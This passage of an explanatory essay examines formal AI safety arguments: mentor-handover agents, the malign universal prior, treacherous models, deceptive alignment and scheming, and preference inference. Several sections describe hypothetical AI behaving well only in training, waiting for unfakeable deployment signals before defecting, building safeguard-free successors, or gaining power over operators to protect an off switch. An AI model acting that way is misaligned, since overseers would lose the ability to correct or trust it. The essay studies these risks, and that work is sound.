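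The second rule provides safety. The third lets the agent learn from its mentors, who do all the deliberate exploring because the agent could fall into a trap if it explored on its own. With a discount factor of 0.99, the scheduled turns alone give the mentors a large share of the work for a long time.

| Step | Chance that a turn begins | Length of a turn | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
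| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | about 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | about 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 steps | about 4% |

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. A step counts as a failure if some mentor, taking over at that point, would earn more than the agent by at least a fixed margin $\epsilon$. The expected number of failures in the first $T$ steps grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and constant factors, the bound is 10,000 failures in a million steps (1 per cent) and 100 million in a trillion (0.01 per cent). The theorem covers all mentors whose chance of being drawn is not negligible. Cohen and Hutter had shown only that their agent eventually matches a single mentor, and gave no rate.

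### Why the agent does not cause simple events first

The safety proof again adds a clause to models of the world. Here $\xi$ is AIXI's mixture, extended to include the reward $-L$.

1. Take any program that has predicted the history correctly so far, and any stopping program that halts at the present moment. A fixed set of instructions can combine them into a new environment, which copies the first program until the second one halts and gives $-L$ for ever after that.
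2. Let $M_{\text{stop}}$ be the probability that a random program halts at exactly this moment. It is at least $2^{-K_{\text{stop}}}$, since the shortest stopping program alone contributes that much. If the fixed instructions take $i$ bits, the combined environments hold at least $2^{-i} M_{\text{stop}}$ of the posterior weight.
3. In those environments the future is worth $-L$, and in all others it is worth at most 1. The value of every policy is therefore at most $1 - (L+1)\,2^{-i} M_{\text{stop}}$.
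4. If $M_{\text{stop}}$ is at least $2^{i+1}/(L+1)$, this is $-1$ or less, so a mentor takes over.
5. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. When the agent acts for itself, its best action has a value above $-1$, so that action cannot lead to a moment as novel as step 4 describes.

If $L$ is one million, the agent hands over control when it assigns a probability of about two in a million to the reward being $-L$ from then on.

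The first occurrence of $E$ has a stopping complexity of at most $K(E)$ plus a constant. Ebtekar and Cohen's Corollary 6 follows. There is a constant $C$ such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

then the optimising policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee can fail if the observations are unlucky, and it depends on the complexity of the true environment. This one holds on every history, and $L$ depends only on the event and the constant. It also doesn't weaken with age, because an event with the same $K(E)$ gets the same protection at step ten and at step ten billion.

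A larger $L$ also extends the theorem's protection to repeat occurrences of $E$. The optimising policy can cause the $n$th occurrence only if $n \log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $K(E)$ is 20 bits, $L$ is $2^{30}$ and we ignore $C$, the agent leaves the first 37 occurrences to the mentors, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent causing later ones. Repetition by mentors can make a new practice familiar enough for the agent to use, but it can also do this for a mistake.

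### What the guarantee costs

An event that takes 20 bits to recognise needs an $L$ of about a million, still ignoring $C$. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety during its whole life by

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment of 100 bits, this is $2^{20} \times 100 \times 69.3$, or about 7 billion steps. At one step per second, that takes about 230 years.

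| Bits needed to recognise the event | $L$ needed | Bound on expected safety handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 7 billion |
| 30 | 1 billion | 7 trillion |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 9 × 10³³ |

The added clause has only about $2^{-K(E)}$ of the weight, so to bring the value down to $-1$, the loss $L$ has to be about $2^{K(E)}$ times as large as an ordinary reward, doubling with every bit of $K(E)$. But the agent applies the same $L$ to every other doubt, so it also hands over when it has an equally small doubt about something harmless.

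The 7 billion is an upper bound, and the proof shows when the true number would be lower. At each step the mixture gives some probability to future negative rewards, counting later ones for less. Negative rewards never arrive, so the agent gradually loses confidence in the models that predict them. In this example, the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's lifetime is at most about 6,900. If $L$ is exactly a million, a safety handover requires a probability of at least $1/L$, or one in a million, so the expected number of handovers is at most about 6.9 billion. The agent would approach that number only if nearly all of the sum came from probabilities just large enough to cause a handover, because larger ones would use up the sum in fewer handovers.

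The step count gives a rough lower figure for the number of safety handovers. Early steps are easy to describe by their number alone, so the agent treats all of them as novel. If we ignore constants, a mentor has to choose every action for roughly the first 6,500 steps. The expected number of handovers in this example is therefore between several thousand and 7 billion, and nobody has narrowed the range.

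The constant $C$ could make all these figures much larger. It depends on the universal machine and on the length of the instructions that join the two programs. If $C$ were 30 bits, the 20-bit event would need an $L$ of about $10^{15}$.

A large $L$ also weakens Ebtekar and Cohen's performance guarantee. Their exact bound on the agent's shortfall contains a term of about $4L^2\,T^{2/3}\ln(1/w(\mu))$, even with a single mentor. The bound limits a sum of squared shortfalls, each at most 1, so it is informative only when it is below $T$. With $L$ at a million and a 100-bit environment, this happens only after about $3 \times 10^{43}$ steps. The agent may perform well long before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

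### Are catastrophes simple?

Twenty bits is less than three characters of text, and a useful description of a catastrophe is surely longer. Even if we could compress a hundred-character sentence to one bit per character, $L$ would have to be about $10^{30}$, and the program would also need some way to interpret the words.

The requirement is less strict than it seems, because the program can recognise any simple event that first happens at the same moment as the catastrophe, instead of the catastrophe itself. A pandemic is hard to define, but the action that starts one might also be the first to open a particular freezer. A simple event shortly beforehand can also help, but less reliably, because the agent hands over control when that event happens and the mentor may keep it for only one step. The agent may then regain control before the harm occurs, unless the mentor recognises the danger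 in time and changes course or shuts the agent down.

A program must also be able to decide from the history whether the event has happened. The history contains only the agent's actions, observations and rewards, so it has no direct record of a disaster the agent did not observe. The program could instead infer that an action will cause harm far away, but it would need a model of that part of the world, and that model would make the program longer.

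Cohen and Hutter stress that their theorem holds for events that nobody knows how to describe. Both designs share this property, which is their main attraction. But to choose $\beta$ or $L$, the designers need an upper bound on the event's complexity. The usual way to get one is to write a program that recognises the event, which is the task these designs were meant to avoid. The designers can make $L$ as large as is practical, which covers every event up to a certain complexity, but they cannot know whether the disasters they fear are among those events.

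Neither theorem offers much protection against harms that have a precedent. For example, if an agent's mentors have sometimes given bad medical advice, the agent can do the same without doing anything unprecedented.

### Is a safe mentor enough?

The mentor has an easier job than a human overseer who must recognise and block every dangerous action, because it only has to know a safe action to take itself. But 7 billion handovers are too many for a person, so the mentor might have to be another program, and someone would have to show that program is safe.

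Both theorems also concern only the last step before an event, so their guarantees can be weak, as the coin example shows. Suppose an observer watches the coin choices, and let $E$ be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent sure that they favour heads. If the mentor made every choice with a fair coin, $E$ would probably never happen. Cohen and Hutter prove that with their agent it certainly will. Their safety theorem also applies to $E$, so if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent probably won't take the last step to $E$. Together, these results imply that the mentor probably makes the toss that convinces the observer, after the agent has brought the evidence almost to that point.

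A mentor who is safe when acting alone may therefore be unsafe in a situation the agent has created. For example, a careful driver who takes over a car already speeding on ice may crash whatever she does. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions, and that researchers need to study whether a mentor can stay safe under those conditions.

### Good surprises and successor agents

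Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent can't tell good novelty, such as a cure for a disease, from bad novelty, such as a new disease. So if a simple event requires a performance that no mentor can achieve, the agent won't achieve it either. The agent can still do better than its mentors through many small improvements, none of which is a simple event that has never happened before. More adventurous mentors would let it do more, if somebody could verify that they are safe.

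The agent might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard. A mentor who then takes over from the original agent may have no power over the successor. Launching a successor is an unprecedented event, so with a large enough $L$ the agent would leave the launch to a mentor. But the agent could assemble the successor from steps that each look familiar, and the shortest program that recognises the result might be long. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open.

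The agent plans as if it will never hand over to its mentors, which weakens its reason to escape them. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with an agent that has an off switch and plans as if nobody will ever press it. That agent has no direct reason to protect the switch. But if it learns that its operators believe the switch works and will recycle the agent for scrap after pressing it, it has a reason to persuade them otherwise or to gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because the handover depends on its internal calculation and not on an outside signal, but they don't prove this.

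### The safeguard depends on very small probabilities

Like AIXI, the Golden Handcuffs agent is uncomputable. No computer can check exactly whether the value has fallen to $-1$. Cohen and Hutter show how to restrict the models to programs with limited running time, which protects against events that a program can recognise quickly. They also give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it is practical only for very simple sets of models.

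Approximation is harder here than in ordinary prediction. A predictor loses almost nothing by ignoring a hypothesis with weight one in a million, but in the Golden Handcuffs agent such hypotheses cause the handover. An agent that meets something new also has a rare history, and Li and Teng's approximate predictor was useless after histories of that kind despite its small average error. So a test of average accuracy would not show whether an approximate agent will hand over when it should.

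## Can a preference for short programs favour models with goals of their own?

In the proofs about imitators and cautious agents, a hypothesis that changes its behaviour is an ordinary hypothesis with an added clause, such as "behave normally until the street door opens, then do something else", and each clause makes the program longer. Some researchers think a short program could change its behaviour in the same way without the clause, because it contains something with goals of its own that behaves well only while this serves those goals. They have made this claim about both the programs in the universal prior and the networks that developers train.

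### Inhabitants of a simulated universe

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior is "malign". He meant that some of its most influential programs simulate worlds whose inhabitants try to manipulate whoever uses the prior. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail:

1. The prior considers only a program's length, so a few lines of code that simulate a universe for billions of years weigh as much as any other program of that length.
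2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
3. Some of the inhabitants discover that their universe has simple laws, and conclude that it has a good deal of weight in universal priors used elsewhere.
4. They want influence over other universes, so they take control of the places in their own that a short program would be likely to read as its output.
5. They use those places to send accurate predictions of the data that somebody in another universe is feeding to a universal prior. Their program therefore keeps its weight. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they send a false one that suits them.

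For the second step, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for reading the output, and rounds the total up to 16. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The figure for the rule comes from programmers who compete to write the shortest code, but the figure for the starting pattern is a guess.

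A program that describes the data directly is not necessarily shorter than one that simulates a civilisation that outputs the data. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is indirect: put an ordinary program inside quotation marks and pass it to the ordinary interpreter.

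Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth. The lengths below are invented, except that 130 bits is about Xu's 16 bytes.

| Part of the description | Program that simulates our universe | Program with scheming inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the simulated universe | 300 bits | 130 bits |
| The inhabitants decide to try | – | 7 bits |
| They choose our universe as a target | – | 300 bits |
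| Finding the camera's data | 370 bits | 30 bits |
| **Total** | **670 bits** | **467 bits** |

Specifying a decision by the inhabitants takes extra bits because only some of the programs like theirs contain inhabitants who decide that way. If 1 per cent do, it takes about 7 bits.

The program with the inhabitants is 203 bits shorter, entirely because it needs fewer bits to find the camera. The direct program uses about 270 bits to pick out one place among the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms of the observable universe, and another 100 bits to decode the camera's signal. The inhabitants consider only data that somebody is using, with a universal prior, to make an important decision. If our universe contains a billion such data streams, choosing one takes 30 bits.

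Xu argues that a program doesn't need an extra clause to predict well and then turn malign. Its inhabitants work out for themselves that they should predict well first, just as people can form a plan that isn't written into the laws of physics. This answers the objection that the extra clause would make malign programs longer, so a preference for short programs should favour honest ones.

Dominance still limits how often the inhabitants can mislead the predictor. If the true program takes 670 bits and the world is deterministic, the mixture can give the correct symbol a probability of 1/1,024 or less at most 67 times. However, a single false prediction may be enough for the inhabitants to achieve their goals.

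### What the inhabitants would have to know

Christiano and Cohen debated the argument in 2021 under Cohen's post *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen's main objection was that the inhabitants cannot see the program's output. Output instructions have no effect on the simulated world, so no experiment there can reveal them. In his example, a machine has 80 output instructions, and each might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, so a correct guess carries a penalty of about 127 bits.

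In the invented example, another 127 bits would still leave the inhabitants' program 76 bits shorter. Cohen's stronger point is that sensible agents don't act on such a guess. If the inhabitants value influence elsewhere only slightly, they won't toss a coin and then behave as though they valued nothing else. They also have a reason to leave the output alone. If someone is simulating them because their world predicts well, a false prediction may end the simulation.

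Christiano replied that a civilisation can ignore every output rule it cannot influence and work on many of the others at once, so it doesn't need to guess a single rule. It could, for example, control the highest-energy events in its universe or build enormous structures. The direct program also needs an output rule, one that happens to read an ordinary camera. He thinks the rules a civilisation could control have far more weight in total than such a rule.

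Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about a third kind of program, which picks an important data stream directly and predicts it honestly, without involving any inhabitants. In the example, it would still need 330 bits to choose our universe and the camera. It would be shorter than the inhabitants' program if it could define "data used with a universal prior for an important decision" in fewer than 137 bits. Cohen thinks such a definition is short enough to compete. Christiano expects it to be longer than the laws of the simplest universe with life in it, because describing a universal prior inside a program is cumbersome. Nobody has written either program, so both views rely on intuitions about code length.

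Another difficulty is that the inhabitants live in a computable world, so they can't compute the universal prior they want to influence. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist considers the case where they can only approximate it. Someone would then have to show that influencing the approximation also influences the real prior. Xu considers the more practical problem of simulating other universes in enough detail to find a target. He thinks this might be worthwhile if the same work gives the inhabitants influence in many universes, but calls the amount of work required an empirical question.

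Groups of inhabitants might also want opposite things and cancel each other out. Xu suggests they could avoid this by lottery. If a hundred equally influential universes each had a 1 per cent chance of using its influence, each would get about a hundredth of the gains on average without competing with the rest.

Someone using the prior could defend against all of them by choosing the universal machine at random, for instance by using very precise historical records as the source of randomness. The inhabitants would then have to reproduce those records to know which prior they were trying to influence. This defence may fail if their universe has enough computing power, or if groups in different universes can cooperate.

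### Is the problem peculiar to the universal prior?

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the conclusion that the prior is malign. Any reasoner might decide that it is probably in a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation will choose what it sees next. If it makes predictions on that basis, the supposed simulators influence its decisions even if it never assigns weights to programs.

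A review posted under Xu's essay makes a similar point with a story. Wizards summon an extremely intelligent being to save their world. The being asks why it is itself and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. The laws of the wizards' world don't explain this, but a simulation built around the being would, so it concludes that it is in a simulation and starts serving the simulators. The reviewer thinks this could happen to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and describes the world only through its own observations. A commenter replied that people rarely let such abstract arguments override what is in front of them, and that designers could have an AI stop whenever its motives conflict.

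This version of the argument avoids most disputes about code length, but it assumes that the reasoner takes simulation hypotheses seriously and acts on them. Algorithmic information theory does not establish that a particular reasoner will do either.

Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he gives it some credence, with many reservations. His reason is that Solomonoff induction does not account for the fact that it is running on a computer. This is a mistake for any predictor that is part of the world, and someone might exploit it. A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail when formalised, and adds that a real robot could use only an approximation of Solomonoff induction, to which the argument might not apply. Wyeth's post is the newest of the ten listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong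 index last edited in February 2026.

### Can a Bayesian imitator exclude treacherous models?

The same worry applies to a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what a person would do. Some of its models might predict accurately for years and then predict a harmful action. The pessimistic imitator avoids acting on such a model by asking for help when plausible models disagree. Cohen presented this imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and the discussion quickly turned to how many questions it would have to ask.

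Christiano described a bad case in which the imitator has $N$ equally weighted models, one of them correct, and must make $N$ potentially catastrophic decisions. The wrong models take turns disagreeing with the correct one about which action to take, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows with $1/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the weight of the correct model, which Christiano thought might be smaller than $2^{-10^{14}}$.

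Cohen thought this case was a preposterous description of the early stages. Most wrong models also make mistakes on ordinary data, so a single answer eliminates a large share of them. Later, the important comparison is between the weight of the treacherous models and that of the correct one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise. Suppose the person always chooses predictably between two actions, 0 and 1. Suppose also that the treacherous models have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and the correct model has a weight of at least $\delta$.

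1. Discard every model with a weight below $\delta$.
2. Add up the weights of the remaining models that predict 0, and do the same for 1.
3. If the remaining models all agree, or one total exceeds the other by more than $\varepsilon$, take the action with the larger total. The treacherous models cannot have changed which action wins.
4. Otherwise ask the person, and discard every model that predicted wrongly.

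While the honest models still hold most of the weight, a question arises only when the two totals are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. After that, each answer removes at least one model of weight $\delta$ or more. The number of questions is therefore of order

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-90}$ and $\delta$ is $2^{-100}$, the number of questions is about 90 + 1,024, ignoring constants. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{100}$ times $\delta$, the number is about $10^{30}$.

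Christiano accepted the calculation for a predictable person but thought the second figure quite possible. A model of a person might take a trillion bits, so an intended model that took 100 bits more than a treacherous one would be only one part in ten billion longer, which would hardly be surprising.

Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model is longer than the honest one. It has to compute what the person would do and then whether to betray them, so removing the second part should leave a shorter, honest program. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it computes that part when it runs. For example, "run this short search, then run the program it finds" can be much shorter than the program it finds. An honest version might be able to reuse the same search, but nobody has shown that this always works.

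Cohen and Christiano also discussed when the treacherous models would act. Cohen argued that many would choose the same few important moments, so one question would expose them all. Christiano replied that the imitator is more likely to ask a question when many models would act at once, so competent models would choose different moments. Neither established how many separate questions the imitator would then have to ask.

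### Does a penalty on computation help?

The simulated civilisations depend on a prior that charges nothing for running time. The speed prior adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of steps. A universe that runs for $2^{300}$ steps before its inhabitants send anything would pay 300 bits, more than their 203-bit advantage in the example. (The program that simulates our own universe would pay a similar price, so a quick, rough predictor might beat both.)

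In 2019, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, considered the related question of whether the smallest circuit that does a task could contain a deceptive model. A circuit computes its answer with a fixed set of logic gates and no loops, so a long calculation needs a large circuit. If developers could find the smallest circuit for a task, it would be too small to simulate a long history of scheming inhabitants, but it might still contain a deceptive model.

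Xu summarises Hubinger's argument that even a very fast program may be malign, because it can run slow parts. Suppose two programs each have to find a network and use it to classify ten images. The first takes 100 steps to find a network that needs 50 steps per image, for a total of 600. The second looks for a network that needs only 10 steps per image, which is harder to find, so the search takes 1,000 steps and the total is 1,100. The faster program therefore uses the slower network. That network performs more computation than the task requires, and in principle some of that computation could serve another goal.

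This example shows that a penalty on total computation does not force every part to be efficient, though it doesn't show that the slow part would be deceptive. Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) described the small amount of work on minimal circuits as a notable exception in a field whose other results were informal or semi-formal.

### Goals learned in training

The second argument concerns neural networks and doesn't need simulated universes. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines a mesa-optimiser as a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser has a different objective from its trainers' but behaves well because it knows what they are looking for. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, quotes these definitions in its teaching material and adds that the system behaves well to keep training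 from changing its goals.

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. He starts with an agent that was trained to collect a coin but learned to go right, because the coin was always at the edge of the screen. Trainers can correct that mistake by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines them correcting such mistakes until the system fully understands what they want. It may then pursue their objective for its own sake, or pursue something else and satisfy them for the time being. Both systems behave identically in training, so the data cannot favour either, and the outcome depends on which kind the training process tends to produce.

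Program length enters at this point. In the 2021 discussion, Hubinger compared two systems with the same planning procedure. The deceptive one maximises $U_{\text{dec}}$ and the aligned one $U_{\text{al}}$, so

$$K(\text{aligned}) - K(\text{deceptive}) \approx K(U_{\text{al}}) - K(U_{\text{dec}})$$

Almost any long-term goal gives a deceptive system a reason to behave well in training, so $U_{\text{dec}}$ can be very simple. If $U_{\text{dec}}$ took 10 bits to describe and a full description of what the trainers want took 1,000, a preference for short programs would favour the deceptive system by $2^{990}$ to 1.

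But an aligned system may not need to store that full description separately as its goal. A deceptive system needs a model of what the trainers want in order to satisfy them, so its model of the world already contains the 1,000 bits. An aligned system with the same model of the world can have a goal that points to that description. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called such systems corrigibly aligned. The comparison is then between the length of the pointer and the length of the deceptive system's own goal.

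Suppose the rest of the system is the same and a random program fills in the goal. If the pointer takes $p$ bits, it turns up with probability $2^{-p}$. If a share $s$ of randomly written goals would lead to deception, the odds in favour of a deceptive system are about $s \times 2^p$. If $s$ is 1 per cent, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 in favour with a 20-bit pointer and about 3 to 1 against with a 5-bit pointer. Nobody has measured $s$ or $p$, and a small change in the length of the pointer can reverse the result.

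Kosoy objected that a system cannot behave well only in training if it can't tell training from deployment, for example because its trainers draw the inputs for both from the same distribution. Hubinger doubted that trainers could keep any competitive system from telling the two apart. It would learn the date from internet text, and it could wait for a signal the trainers can't fake, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody has yet factorised.

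### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines a related argument based on counting possible systems. On this argument, a system that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to find one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that generalises from its training data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises the data can do anything on other inputs. More functions memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning networks should nearly always fail on new data.

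They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit those examples perfectly. Almost none of them gets even half of the other sums right, yet the network learned to add. Networks that generalise badly also exist close to ones that generalise well. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded failure on data held out from training, and produced classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same kind of task reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

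Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half.

Hubinger replied that he would count algorithms instead of functions. A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* likewise notes that he had not endorsed the version that counts functions. Drawing programs at random with the weights of the universal prior shows the difference. Storing the 992 sums as a table takes about 14,000 bits. If a program for addition takes 500 bits (an invented figure), it turns up about $2^{13{,}500}$ times as often as any one table. Even all possible tables together, with every way of answering the other sums, have very little weight,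 because each has to store the examples.

This way of counting correctly predicts that the network learns to add, so the parody doesn't refute it. But the original argument can no longer rely on there being unlimited possible schemers, because the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, so we again have to compare the pointer with other goals.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a vaguer version of the argument more persuasive: there seem to be many ways for a system to end up a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless there is some reason why training would avoid them all. They replied that the same could once have been said about memorising. That seems a good reason not to use the argument to support a high probability of scheming, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the possibility.

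### When "simple" no longer means "short program"

A network has no program length in the sense used so far, because its developers fix the number of parameters in advance. "Simple" has to mean something else, for example that many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The analogy is fairly natural, since a short program also takes up a large share of all random bit strings. But the invariance theorem only limits how much lengths change between universal machines. If translating between two description languages could change lengths by 1,000 bits, we could not use a 20-bit difference between two goals in one language to work out which is simpler in the other. Nobody has shown that a network's parameters behave like such a language.

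Belrose and Pope make a similar objection. If "simple" means "has a short description in a language suited to what training produces", then simple systems are more likely by definition, but we can't use our ordinary sense of simplicity to identify them. If "simple" means something else, we have to study what training favours. There is evidence that networks tend to learn functions that are simple in some sense, but it doesn't show that a network with a simple goal is itself simple.

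Hubinger himself argues that simplicity decides the outcome only if different training runs all converge on much the same simple solution. If the result depends on the path that training takes, what matters is how many changes each kind of system requires and how much each change improves performance. In 2022 he thought both cases were plausible but leaned slightly towards the first.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network would have a separate goal that training could replace while leaving everything else intact. Keeping general planning machinery that would work for any goal takes a lot of resources, and training usually does better by specialising the whole network. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, given more and more plans to choose from,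 the system would pick absurd ones, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever, rather than blackmail the management. The example shows that an internal score need not work like a goal. It is weaker evidence about systems trained to carry out long plans in the world, where a specialised network might still come to pursue something consistently.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that he thinks most current large language models are "pretty well aligned". He has also argued that good behaviour alone cannot rule out deception, so his assessment counts against the prediction only to the extent that researchers can use evidence other than behaviour to find out why a model behaves well.

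### Which steps are proved?

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses that make the same predictions keep their prior odds | Theorem |
| The mixture's total extra loss is at most about the length of the true program | Theorem |
| The imitator asks of order $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$ questions | Proof sketch for a predictable person, given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ |
| A universe with intelligent life takes 10 to 1,000 bytes | Estimate |
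| A treacherous model is about 100 bits shorter than an honest one | Possibility raised by Christiano; Cohen expects it to be longer |
| Simulated inhabitants would try to influence the prior, and succeed | Intuition |
| A simple goal makes a network that training is more likely to find | Intuition |

The theorems take the program lengths as given, and in both arguments the answer depends on a difference in length that is tiny compared with the whole program. For the universal prior, researchers could make progress by writing the competing programs for a fixed machine and comparing upper bounds on their lengths, though they would still have to guess the inhabitants' choices. For networks, researchers would get more useful evidence by training systems where they know both the intended goal and a simpler rival, then checking which goal the system pursues when the two conflict.

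## Can human values be inferred by looking for the simplest explanation?

To check whether a system has the intended goal, someone must first specify that goal, but nobody can write down everything people care about. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain what people do. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a program that only copies a driver learns to turn right at a particular junction. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for the driver's goal, which is also useful on other roads.

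Most of these methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a more general method has to work out how they decide as well as what they want. Many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve this problem.

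### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two components. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a reward between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

Suppose a person vows to give up cake and then eats a slice. At least five pairs fit this choice (the numbers are invented).

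| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | What the planner does | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | 0.4 | 0.6 | Adds 0.5 to the cake's reward, then takes the higher | Hide the cake |
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher | Offer cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower | Hide the cake |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards | Anything |
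| Weak-willed, negated | −0.4 | −0.6 | Reverses both signs, then does the same as the weak-willed planner | Offer cake |

Most people would choose the weak-willed explanation. Under the negated explanation, the person prefers cake, tries to frustrate that preference, and eats cake only because temptation defeats the attempt. The anti-rational explanation happens to imply sensible advice about cake, but it also implies that everything the person does is a mistake, so a helper who believed it would take away the person's medicine too.

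The vow alone doesn't show what the person really wants, because making a vow is also behaviour. The perfectly rational explanation can give a reward of 1 for making the vow and another for breaking it. To treat the vow as evidence, we have to assume that people usually mean their vows, which is an assumption about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Without assumptions about the planner, a helper therefore can't learn anything about rewards from behaviour. They add a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest loss over one slice of cake is 2. A helper who tosses a coin to decide whether to offer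 the cake or hide it loses at most 1 on average, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

### Why more observations do not help

Inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous even when people are perfectly rational, but that ambiguity is either harmless or resolvable with more information. Doubling every reward is harmless because the same policies remain best. If we can't tell whether the driver turned right to reach a shop or to avoid traffic, we can watch on a day when the shop is closed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that we can identify the rewards exactly if we know of some policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

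No observation can distinguish between planner-reward pairs that fit the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Every pair that fits this policy makes the same predictions, so the odds between any two never change from their prior values. By contrast, an agent unsure about the source of its reward could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera, and the result would refute one of its hypotheses.

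This sort of ambiguity does no harm in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data can favour either theory, so a physicist can use whichever is convenient. But two reward functions that explain the same behaviour can require a helper to do opposite things. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains that we attribute preferences to people here to find out which preferences to satisfy, not to predict their behaviour better.

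### Why the simplest explanation can be a bad one

Only the prior can then decide, and the natural candidate gives more weight to pairs with shorter programs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that three useless pairs are always among the shortest:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the person's policy, and call its length $K_{\min}$.
2. Apply its planner to its reward function. The result is the policy $\pi$.
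3. Build a new pair from $\pi$. For "no preferences", use a planner that always returns $\pi$ and a reward of 0 everywhere. For "perfectly rational", give a reward of 1 to whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 to every other action, and use a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. For "perfectly anti-rational", reverse the sign of those rewards and take the lowest.
4. If the instructions for steps 2 and 3 take at most $c$ bits, each of these degenerate pairs satisfies

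$$K(p, R) \le K_{\min} + c$$

The instructions amount to a loop and a comparison, so $c$ should be small in an ordinary programming language. But $c$ still depends on the universal machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the theorem to machines on which $c$ is small.

The same reasoning applies to negation. A short program can reverse the sign of any reward function and adjust the planner to match, and doing this twice restores the original pair. The shortest programs for a pair and its negation therefore differ in length by at most $c$ bits.

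A penalty on running time doesn't solve the problem, because the planner for "no preferences" ignores the reward function and takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair could meet that condition by using the "no preferences" trick in some situations and the "perfectly rational" trick in the rest.

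### Is the reasonable explanation longer?

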